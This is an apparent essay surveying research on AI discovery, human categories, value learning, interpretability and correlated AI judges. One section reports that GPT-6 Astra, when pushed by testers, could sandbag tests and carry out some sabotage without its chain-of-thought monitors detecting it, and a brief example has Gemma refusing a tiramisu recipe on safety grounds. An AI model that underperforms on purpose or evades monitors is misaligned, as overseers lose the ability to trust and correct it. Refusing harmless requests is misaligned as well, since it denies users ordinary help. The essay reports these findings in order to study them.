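| Algorithm | Purpose | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list | 96.1% | 82.8% | 98.4% |
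| Dijkstra | shortest route through a network | 55.5% | 8.6% | 88.3% |
| Euclid | greatest common divisor | 37.5% | 1.6% | 37.5% |
| Prim | cheapest way to connect all points | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Moore | majority item in a list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strassen | faster matrix multiplication | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 20 | | 30.1% | 6.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the 20 algorithms, including Moore's and Strassen's, were not recovered by any model. Before unlearning, Gemma and the thinking version of Qwen could solve nearly all the problems.

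Moore's algorithm, which fits in a few lines, keeps one candidate and a counter. It adds one when the next item matches the candidate and subtracts one when it doesn't. When the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the candidate. An item that makes up more than half of the list always ends up as the candidate, because there are too few other items to cancel it out. The models already had all the concepts this requires. Qwen's thinking version wrote a working program every time when the researchers spelled out the steps, but never when they gave it only a general hint. A model can therefore fail to find something even when it knows all the concepts involved.

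Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, because unlearning is never complete. This concern is fair for Dijkstra's algorithm. After unlearning, Qwen's thinking version still revealed something about it in 28 percent of the test questions, so some of its successes may have been memory. But unlearning also damaged the models, which lowers the success rates. Gemma scored 82 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems before unlearning and 68 percent on average afterwards. After it unlearned one of the nine algorithms that no model recovered, its score fell to 46 percent.

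The researchers avoided that damage with a gentler intervention, which left the models unchanged and only stopped them from writing words that belong to the algorithm's name. Across four models, including two with 27 and 31 billion parameters, success rates fell by 23 percentage points on average. The drop was large for some difficult algorithms, such as Pollard's method for factoring numbers, and slight for Euclid's algorithm. The models still did well on other reasoning tests.

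Under Goodman's theory this should not happen, because entrenchment belongs to classes, not words. A speaker who is forbidden to say "Dijkstra" still has the full record of predictions made with the method. These models lost a good deal, probably because the name helps them recall the rest of what they learned about the method. Unlike entrenchment, what a model has learned about a human category can depend on the category's label.

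### Gravity with a different exponent

Neither zero nor Moore's algorithm had a well-entrenched rival. In benchmarks with altered laws, the altered law's rival is the textbook law, which appears many times in the model's training data but is false in the simulation.

An earlier collection of 239 equation-finding problems, LLM-SRBench, was only partly suitable for this. In 111 of them the equation is a known law in rearranged form, so a model can recall the law and rearrange it. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, changed the laws themselves. They took 12 laws of physics and made 108 false versions by changing exponents and operations. Newton's law of gravity says that the force between two masses is

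> F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

One altered version has r^1.5 in place of r², and a harder one also replaces the product of the masses with the square of their sum:

> F = G′ × (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5

The model chooses the masses and the distance, and the simulator returns a measurement. It has ten rounds, with up to 20 settings in each. Suppose it starts with two equal masses. The force then changes by these factors:

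| Change to the experiment | Textbook law | Altered exponent | Altered exponent and masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the distance | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Double both masses | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Double one mass | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |

The exponent is easy to find by varying the distance, but the role of the masses is harder to find. Anyone who always uses two equal masses *m* can't distinguish the product from the squared sum, because (m + m)² is 4m² and the unknown constant absorbs the 4. These measurements support both hypotheses, as with "green" and "grue". Physicists have been predicting with products of masses for three centuries, so Goodman's rule favours the product, which is wrong in this world. A single measurement with unequal masses is enough to correct the error.

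OpenAI's GPT-5 found 76 percent of the altered laws overall, but only 40 percent of the hardest kind, which were difficult laws embedded in complicated experiments that involved other equations. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 65 percent overall and 17 percent of the hardest kind. The other nine models each found less than 6 percent of the hardest kind. Successors to these 2025 models would probably score higher.

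The accuracy score treats all wrong equations alike, so it doesn't show how often a model submitted the textbook law. The differences between subjects are weak, indirect evidence that knowing the textbook laws was not the main obstacle. If it had been, the models should have done worst on altered versions of the best-known laws. Instead, they did worst on altered versions of the Bose–Einstein distribution, the most obscure of the 12 laws, averaging 18 percent. But its formula is also more complicated than most, which could explain the low score.

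Models do seem to stick to their first guesses. Zheng and colleagues gave them a tool for running code and found that it helped the weaker models but slightly hurt the stronger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 51 to 41 percent. The researchers suspect that the stronger models used the tool to fit numbers to a formula they had already chosen when they should have been looking for another.

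Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *DiscoverPhysics*, whose 22 simulated worlds differ more from textbook physics. The worlds include invisible particles, forces that vary with time and an extra dimension of space. Every model was told at the start that the laws might differ from ours. To pass, a model had to predict the motion of new particles to within a set error and explain the physics well enough to satisfy a language-model judge.

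Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five. GPT-5.5 passed 22 percent on a single attempt and 36 percent within five. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a law early and then adjusting the numbers in it. The model came up with that law itself, perhaps only minutes earlier, so a long record of use in human text can't explain why the model keeps it. The pattern more closely resembles Scorzato's complaint about theories that survive by accumulating corrections.

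Both models failed in the worlds with hidden structure. They had concepts such as dark matter and extra dimensions, about which physicists have written a great deal, but did not apply them. According to Wiemann and colleagues, the usual cause was too few or badly chosen experiments.

Models have also failed to use the textbook law when it was right. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* reports that Mullainathan's team gave data on orbits to three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as to the small model the team had trained. The large models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but the forces they gave implied strange laws with little resemblance to Newton's, which must have appeared countless times in their training data. So a law can have an enormous record in a model's training text and still not be the one the model projects.

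Good predictions, at least for cases like those a model has seen, are therefore a poor guide to whether it has found the law. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses a stricter test, scoring a system on its forecasts for experiments under new conditions. The small planetary model would have failed this test, because its predictions broke down for solar systems unlike those in its training data.

### Noticing that something is odd

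In all these benchmarks the model is told that there is a law to find, whereas Becquerel in 1896 was not. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left out this hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They placed 12 models in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes and asked them to explore freely. The models could push, throw and hold objects and build instruments such as a pendulum. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law of physics was false. For example, two balls might rise whenever they came close to each other.

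A discovery counted only if the model's report stated the law correctly and the model's own experiments supported every claim. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, managed this in 17 percent of its runs on the altered scenes, and the other 11 models never did. The gap is less dramatic than it sounds, since Claude Opus 5 also stated the correct law in 17 percent of its runs, but none of its reports met the standard of evidence. Another OpenAI model judged whether reports met that standard.

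In one scene, a force drives a red ball north, and any push or throw briefly suspends the force. While holding a different ball, Astra noticed the red one start moving. It dropped its planned experiment, measured the delay and worked out the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement and went on with its plan. Critics of conservatism worry about this kind of failure to respond to an anomaly, and it seems to be common. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis of models' reasoning in eight sciences, which found that the models ignored evidence in 68 percent of cases.

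Astra also showed how a good experiment settles a question that past observations leave open. In another scene, a red ball and a blue ball collided twice, changing colours the first time and changing back the second. This could happen either because colliding balls swap colours or because each ball flips between red and blue. Astra then made two red balls collide. Both stayed red, which rules out flipping, since flipping would have turned them blue.

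Some models made the opposite mistake and reported strange physics where there was none. The fifteenth scene obeyed ordinary laws, and the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it for false alarms or unsupported explanations. DeepSeek's model reported that a grey tile was slippery after comparing pushes on a ball that was already moving. A bias toward familiar physics would not produce that error, so careless experimenting explains both kinds of error better than conservatism does.

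Astra's discovery rate rose to 29 percent when the researchers told it that laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene. Some of its failures therefore came from not noticing that a law had been altered, but it missed most of the altered laws even with this help. Raising its limit from 100 to 500 turns made no difference, because it usually stopped after about 40.

### How many falsehoods per discovery?

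A model must go beyond its training text to make discoveries, but it will sometimes be wrong when it does. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) derive limits on how discovery and error are related.

They start from an old method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The next butterfly then has roughly a 20 percent chance of belonging to a species not yet in the net. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a training set, written μ, estimates how much truth the training set leaves out.

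Statements outside the training set differ in how plausible they are. The theory assumes a "frontier" of candidates that the data make plausible without settling them. Each candidate on the frontier has a probability of being true between α and β. A discovery is a true statement from the frontier. Whatever the method of training, it follows that

> α / (1 − α) ≤ discoveries / frontier falsehoods ≤ β / (1 − β)

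where both quantities are expected shares of what the model states. A further result limits the discoveries themselves:

> discoveries ≤ β × (μ + c + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N))

Here *c* measures how badly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of statements, *N* is the number of training documents, and δ is the chance that an unlucky training set breaks the limit. There is also a minimum:

> discoveries ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − c − 3e⁻ᵐ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / N))

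The new symbols are ρ, the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, and *m*, which is larger when true statements are rarer there.

If α = 0.1, β = 0.5, μ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, and the training set is large and well matched enough that the error terms vanish, the model will produce between one and nine frontier falsehoods for every discovery. Discoveries will make up between 1 and 10 percent of its statements.

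The derivation assumes that each training document contains one statement, which is true, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that unseen statements outside the frontier are all equally likely to be true. It also assumes that when statements are grouped by the probability the model assigns them, no group contains both frontier candidates and statements from the training set.

The theory requires true training data, which excludes the cases at issue here, such as a corpus in which whales are fish or kidney estimates depend on race. It also fixes the list of possible statements in advance, so it can describe a model that produces a new statement in the existing vocabulary, but not one that adds a word like "radioactive". Even μ depends on a choice of categories. For materials, Uzunoglu and colleagues counted a fact as unique if its combination of chemical elements appeared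 only once. For DNA, they counted a sequence as unique if it shared no more than 150 of its 200 bases with any other. A different grouping would give the same data a different μ, so Goodman's point about grue applies here too.

Their experiments are more persuasive than the general theory. They trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data in which the share of unique facts ranged from none to all. For materials, they tested whether the models could name the exact formula of a substance that had entered a public database after the models' knowledge ended. Both models succeeded more often as the share of unique facts rose, even when the researchers kept the number of different element combinations constant, so variety alone does not explain the improvement. In a separate test with materials from the same period as the training data, false answers rose along with the discoveries.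 When the researchers trained a model several times over on the same data, the advantage of unique facts disappeared.

These results support a limited version of the charge against entrenchment. Data that repeat the same few combinations make a model less able to discover others. But the repeated combinations were no older than the unique ones, and every discovery was a new arrangement of known elements, so the experiments don't show that established categories prevent new ones from forming.

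### New theorems and new concepts

The models in the zero and algorithm experiments are tiny by 2026 standards. Much larger systems have produced results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and Uzunoglu and colleagues mention two that appeared while they were at work. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI constructed a fluid flow that breaks down in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for fluids.

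On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes claim. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the rest, which don't, could contain errors, The Next Web reported. Until mathematicians have read those, we won't know how much the model has proved.

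Results like these make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat what they have read. They also show why the limits on discoveries and falsehoods matter less in mathematics than elsewhere. The limits apply to everything a model states, but a proof checker can discard the false statements, so people see a much higher ratio of discoveries to falsehoods. A materials scientist has no such filter and must make each substance to find out whether the model is right.

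Whether the results contain new concepts is a separate question. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials, expressions such as x² + 3xy, to turn several numbers into equally many new ones. The conjecture is that if a certain determinant, calculated from a rule's derivatives, is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can undo the first. A counterexample in three dimensions consists of three polynomials. To check it, one calculates the determinant and finds two different inputs that give the same output. Finding those polynomials was a great achievement, but the concepts used, polynomials and determinants, are centuries old.

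The history of algebra has examples of both kinds of progress. In 1824 Niels Abel published a proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois introduced the concept of a group to explain which equations do have such a solution. Mathematicians, physicists and chemists have since used groups to study symmetry in subjects unknown to Galois. Lean could check both men's proofs, but it could not have shown in 1832 that the concept of a group was worth keeping, which became clear only after decades of use.

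The new manuscripts will need the same kind of test. One of them gives a new result about an old object, the zero-free region of the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians have studied since the 1890s. Somebody could go through all 722 manuscripts, list the definitions that appear in no earlier work, and check in a few years which ones other mathematicians have adopted. For now, the best evidence of new concepts is modest, such as the small abstractions that Mullainathan saw in the refutation of Erdős's conjecture. The evidence that AI systems can prove new things with old concepts is much stronger.

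People also chose most of the famous problems. The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939, and another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested it to Alpöge. Astra did much worse in the glass room, where it had to find its own question and had no proof checker.

### Which questions scientists take up

AI could also make science more conservative through its effect on the people who use it. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu, Li and Evans studied 41.3 million papers from the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with an almost 5 percent narrower collective range of topics and 22 percent less engagement between scientists.

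The researchers think AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data. The figures are correlations, and the causation may partly run the other way, because AI is easiest to use in fields with good data. Many of the tools in these papers were image classifiers and other prediction systems, not language models, and a tool that proposes hypotheses might have a different effect. A loss of 5 percent is also small compared with the growth in the number of papers.

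Still, the explanation is plausible, and it describes a form of conservatism that doesn't depend on what any model has learned. Most prediction tools need thousands of labelled examples, and people have labelled things by the categories they already use. In 1898 Marie Curie could not have trained such a tool to recognise radioactive substances, because hardly anyone had measured any before her.

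## Learning values and reading reasoning: are human categories safer?

Holding a model to human categories might prevent some discoveries, but it might also make the model safer. "Safer" here can mean that people can predict how the model will extend an instruction to cases nobody mentioned, that they can read what it is reasoning about, or that its generalizations are correct.

A model can be safe in one of these ways and not in another. Suppose a guest with a fish allergy asks a kitchen assistant to serve no fish. The guest expects it to leave out salmon but still offer beef. An assistant that recognised only groups based on descent might leave out beef too, because any such group that includes all fish also includes cows. Here the everyday category makes the assistant's response predictable. But a doctor who trained before 2021 could also easily predict and read the answers of a medical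 model that still applies the retired race factor to kidney estimates and writes the factor out, and this wouldn't make the estimates any better.

### Learning what people approve of

Most of the experiments concern prediction, but Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) consider how AI systems learn values in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They imagine a household robot whose owner scolds it for stealing candy. The owner wants it to avoid similar wrongs without first committing each one, and which wrongs count as similar depends on how the robot groups actions. A robot that groups them as people do might learn faster and do less harm while learning.

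The researchers wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were. Another 200 scored them from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, including morality, fairness and loyalty. The learner was a simple program with a fixed table of similarities. It predicted the score of an untried action from the scores of similar actions it had tried.

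Their theory shows how a bad table leads to bad choices. In the simplest case, the program has tried two actions and is considering a third:

> predicted score = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the scores of the tried actions, d is their similarity to each other, and c is the similarity of the new action to each of them. Suppose that 0 is neutral and that stealing a coin and refusing to pay a taxi driver both scored −10. If people would put both c and d at 0.6, the prediction for the new action is −7.5. A program whose table has 0.2 for c predicts only −2.5, so it is more likely to try the action. The same error in d moves the prediction to −10, which does less damage. In simulations, a table that was too different from the correct one did worse than no table.

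The tables in the main experiment came from 20 language models. Their correlations with people's similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4's the highest. The program spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the actions and learning their scores, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Among the untried actions, programs with more human-like tables chose ones with higher average morality scores (a correlation of 0.63) and made fewer bad choices, meaning actions that scored below 50 (−0.69). Eight of the other nine values showed the same pattern. The exception was an action's difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues think varies too much from person to person. When they gradually shifted each model's table towards the human one, the results improved for every model, so the similarities themselves probably explain why results differed between models.

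They also tried a table that measured only how alike two descriptions were in length, and in some runs they made length the thing to learn. The results for the 1,000 learning rounds were:

| Similarity table | What the program had to learn | Average score | Bad choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 38 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 |
| Human | Length | 70.2 | 72 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 |

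Human-like grouping helped a great deal with learning a human value and slightly hindered learning a target that had nothing to do with people. But length is a weak alternative when the subject is morality. The morality score treated as correct was also only the average rating from 20 English-speaking internet users in the United States. A program that learns this score well becomes predictable to people like them, whether or not they are right about the actions.

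The benefit almost disappeared in modern chat models. Nine of them played the same game in text, and most averaged less than one immoral choice. The correlation between human-like similarity ratings and average score was only 0.1. Chat models have already had extensive training on what people approve of, so a useful test would need actions that are less obviously right or wrong than stealing a quarter.

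### Two maps of the same town

A system can also misjudge what people want by assuming that they see the world the way it does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can only reach through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows the building is unlocked, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

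Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for working out what someone wants from what they do. The standard version looks for the preferences that would make a person's route sensible on the true map. Rane and colleagues wrote a version that infers the preferences and the person's own map together. They tested both versions on simulated walkers in small mazes, some of whom did not know about certain passages. In the hardest case, such a walker preferred a goal that was within reach in only one of three mazes. The standard version assigned high confidence to the wrong preference. The new version identified the right one, as did 70 of 100 human participants, nearly all of whom also got the three easier cases right.

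The researchers also give an upper limit on how much a wrong assumption about someone's map can cost:

> loss ≤ R × m × γ / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest possible reward. The mismatch *m* measures how far the person's beliefs about the results of an action differ from the truth, and γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. The last factor is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 90 when γ is 0.9. The actual loss may be far smaller, but a system that plans many steps ahead can lose more by misjudging what a person believes about the results of actions.

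In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can align their values. The bakery example supports a slightly different conclusion, that we have reason to give a model human categories but not to deny it others. An observer who shared Alice's ignorance would understand her preference but could not lead her to the bakery. To help her, an observer needs her map as well as the true one. Similarly, when a customer who doesn't know that jade is two minerals asks for "more jade like this", a dealer who does know needs to understand the customer's category as well as the two minerals.

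### Sorting pictures as people do

Image models offer a more direct test, because researchers can change how a model groups things and see what else changes. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. They started with judgements from people who had picked the odd one out of three objects. They adjusted one model until its choices resembled people's, then used it to produce judgements about a much larger set of photographs. Finally, they trained other models to imitate the first, with a penalty for moving too far from what those models had already learned.

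Before this training, one standard classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. The researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people and measured how often each model picked the majority's answer. Random guessing would match that answer a third of the time.

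| Type of judgement | Models before | Models after | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models gained most on broad categories, where they ended up closer to the majority than a typical person was. Two Gemini models from 2025, which process both text and images, did about as well as the better image models had before the extra training.

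The training also helped with ordinary tasks. When models had to classify pictures after seeing one labelled example of each class, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that human groupings can make a model more accurate, but mostly when people also wrote the labels that define accuracy. Quine's marsupial mouse would be a harder case. Most people shown a house mouse, a marsupial mouse and a kangaroo would probably pick the kangaroo as the odd one out, and a model that learned from them would be worse at predicting the marsupial mouse's anatomy. Muttenthaler and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that future work look for ways to learn from human knowledge without adopting its imperfections.

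### New words for a model's concepts

A model that groups things as people do should also be easier to understand. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that this will be enough. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, even where the two seem to coincide. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity tracked a text's sentiment, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give it a new name, to remind researchers that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. In Goodman's terms, the word "sentiment" is entrenched through long use, but applying it to the unit does not entrench the class that the unit picks out.

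Some machine concepts have no human counterpart at first. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised expert players, and nobody has yet identified the general idea behind it. In chess, however, Lisa Schut and her colleagues extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero in 2023 and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

To create a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add an item to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. The rest of the model stays as it was, so prompts without the word give the same answers as before. They made three such words for Gemma, an open model from Google:

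- One stood for keeping to a requested length. Without it, Gemma never wrote answers as long as the test required. With it, Gemma often did.
- One stood for variety. When asked to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of having found the number was only about 20 percent. Random guessing does better than that with 10 guesses, and the new word brought a large improvement.
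- One stood for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Gemma gave its "extremely good" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good" ones 3.2. For a tiramisu recipe, the "extremely not good" answer was a refusal on safety grounds.

The first two words express human concepts to the model, and only the third expresses one of the model's concepts to people. The third also has the least impressive result. A difference of 0.6 points shows that the word has some effect, but people still have to guess its meaning from examples.

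One objection is that ordinary language can already describe any concept, given enough words. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are hard to combine. "House" is useful partly because people can build "houseboat" and "courthouse" from it. Another objection is that larger models trained on more human data will come to share our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues answer that a system with superhuman skill will probably move further from human concepts, since people don't yet know how to do what it does.

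In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their new words. To check an explanation, the researchers put it into a prompt and measured whether it had the intended effect on the model. Some of the words that passed looked unrelated to the concept, and the researchers call these "machine-only synonyms". They weaken the case for staying with human vocabulary, because a model can respond to a familiar word in a way that no reader would expect.

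### Reading GPT-6 Astra

Many models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate text that leads to an answer, and developers now rely on monitors that search it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's stronger wording, "a substantial decrease".

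These findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

None of this shows that Astra reasons in less human categories. OpenAI measured how much the written text reveals, and a model can leave out an ordinary thought, such as that it is failing a test on purpose. Reasoning in human categories is therefore readable only if the model also writes down the parts that matter.

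A change in design could remove more of the written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. The safety experts it quotes feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor.

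### Features that people cannot see

A model limited to the features that people notice might be less accurate. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, approaches this through images altered to mislead a classifier. In the best-known example, a classifier correctly identified a panda, but after a change too faint for people to see, it labeled the image a "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence. Researchers at first thought such errors meant that the networks had learned accidental noise in their training pictures.

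Two experiments that Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues published in 2019 changed this view. In one, networks trained only on altered images classified ordinary photographs well, so the invisible features must carry real information. In the other, the researchers removed those features from the training images, and the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

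Muttenthaler and colleagues' models became both more human-like and more accurate. This need not contradict the results of Ilyas and his colleagues, because the two groups made different changes. Ilyas's group removed information, while Muttenthaler's rearranged how the models grouped pictures and penalised large departures from what the models had already learned. The comparison suggests that a model can gain from human groupings as long as it keeps its other features, though nobody has tested the two methods side by side.

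Buckner connects the invisible features to Goodman's riddle. Quine's appeal to an evolved sense of similarity gives a reason to trust the groupings people find natural, but not to think that others fail. A network without our eyes or evolutionary history might start from different predicates and do just as well. Buckner's main example is protein folding, where AlphaFold, at its first attempt in 2018, beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He speculates that it relied on patterns that people cannot grasp, spread along the whole protein chain.

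A feature can help with prediction and still mislead us about the world. Buckner calls such features artifacts. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where the light came from, but there was no bright ring in the scene. Buckner once lived near a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight gave him migraines. Their visual disturbance was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest, but it wasn't a property of the trees.

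He proposes three ways to tell an artifact from a real feature:

1. Find out which design choices produce it. Engineers did this with the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images, which came from a particular step in the processing.
2. See whether very different methods find the same feature.
3. Intervene on it. If changing the supposed feature of a protein changes how the protein folds, the feature is probably real. Taking a pill for the migraine would have left the forest as it was.

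Intervention seems the best of the three, and it doesn't require anyone to see or name the feature. Comparing methods is less reliable, because methods that look different may make the same errors. When one network misclassifies an altered image, other networks often misclassify it too, and even give it the same wrong label.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The same problem arises when a model and its reviewer share categories. A model that goes beyond its training text produces falsehoods as well as discoveries, so someone has to check its answers. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and its reviewer catches 80 percent of errors of every kind. The reviewer misses two errors. Now suppose that five of the ten errors come from a mistaken category that the reviewer shares and therefore never questions. The reviewer misses all five, plus one of the other five, for a total of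 six.

Researchers have measured shared errors mainly between models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. That sounds low, but the ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result:

> effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

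With n = 10 judges and a correlation of r = 0.21 between their errors, the panel is worth 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. Adding judges hardly helps, since even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes the judges share.

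The correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) are much higher. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But this measure exaggerates the problem, because an error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken idea.

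*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a better measure, which removes the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. By this measure, more capable models make more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and changing the architecture may not be enough to reverse it. If the trend continues, models will become less useful as checks on one another while their errors become harder for people to find.

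No one has shown that human categories are to blame, although all these models learned from much the same human text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised systems built to apply marking criteria, and found that the two kinds of judge went wrong in the same places. The possible causes it lists include shared assumptions from training, overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not separate them.

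Such studies can also miss the errors that matter most here. They often score models against human-written labels or answer keys, and a key can preserve a retired category. One medical benchmark's key, for example, still uses the race factor. Researchers could run a better test by planting errors of equal size in a set of answers, half from a retired category and half from random slips. If human and model reviewers caught the slips much more often, shared categories would be the likely reason.

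Muttenthaler's study already gives some reason to worry about the remedy. The image models grouped pictures in very different ways before they were trained on human judgements, and in much more similar ways afterwards. The researchers did not measure whether the models' remaining errors also became more alike, but anyone who plans to use one such model to check another would need to know.

### Human categories to communicate, others to predict

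People who want models to keep to human categories can argue that a mistake is easier to repair when it is made in familiar terms. The race factor was explicit in the kidney formulas, so a task force could debate it and remove it. If a model had made the same adjustment through thousands of nameless features, nobody would have known what to remove. And when the task is to do what people want, the standard is their own categories, so a model gains little by replacing them.

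The reply is that the factor was in plain view for more than twenty years, and doctors could read it every day without objecting. A model that shares a mistaken category gives its users one more reason to trust that category. In questions about nature, people's groupings don't set the standard. People's judgments of similarity may decide what counts as fish on a menu, but they can't decide which animals have a newly discovered protein.

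Both arguments seem right about the tasks they address. The experiments are also consistent with both, because a model can have both kinds of category. It could use "fish" to interpret a request and descent to predict where the protein occurs. Alice's observer needs two maps for the same reason.

This arrangement makes translation between the two a separate safety problem, because a model might predict with one set of categories and give a plausible explanation in another. To test for that, researchers could show people only the explanation and ask them to predict the model's answers to new cases, or change the feature that the explanation names and see whether the answer changes. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues ran a small version of this kind of test on their models' explanations. If an explanation fails, people can look for a new word and try to learn it, as the grandmasters did, or decline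 to rely on the model where a mistake would be serious.

Reading the explanation will not show whether the prediction is true. To check that, people need a blood test on the animal, a direct measurement of a patient's kidneys, or other evidence that doesn't come from a reviewer with the same categories.

A model also shouldn't use its own categories to change what an instruction covers without telling the user. Some people who are allergic to fish react to chicken too, because the two contain similar proteins. This gives a kitchen assistant a good reason to look beyond the word "fish". It should still leave out the salmon and offer the beef, as the guest expects, but ask about the chicken.
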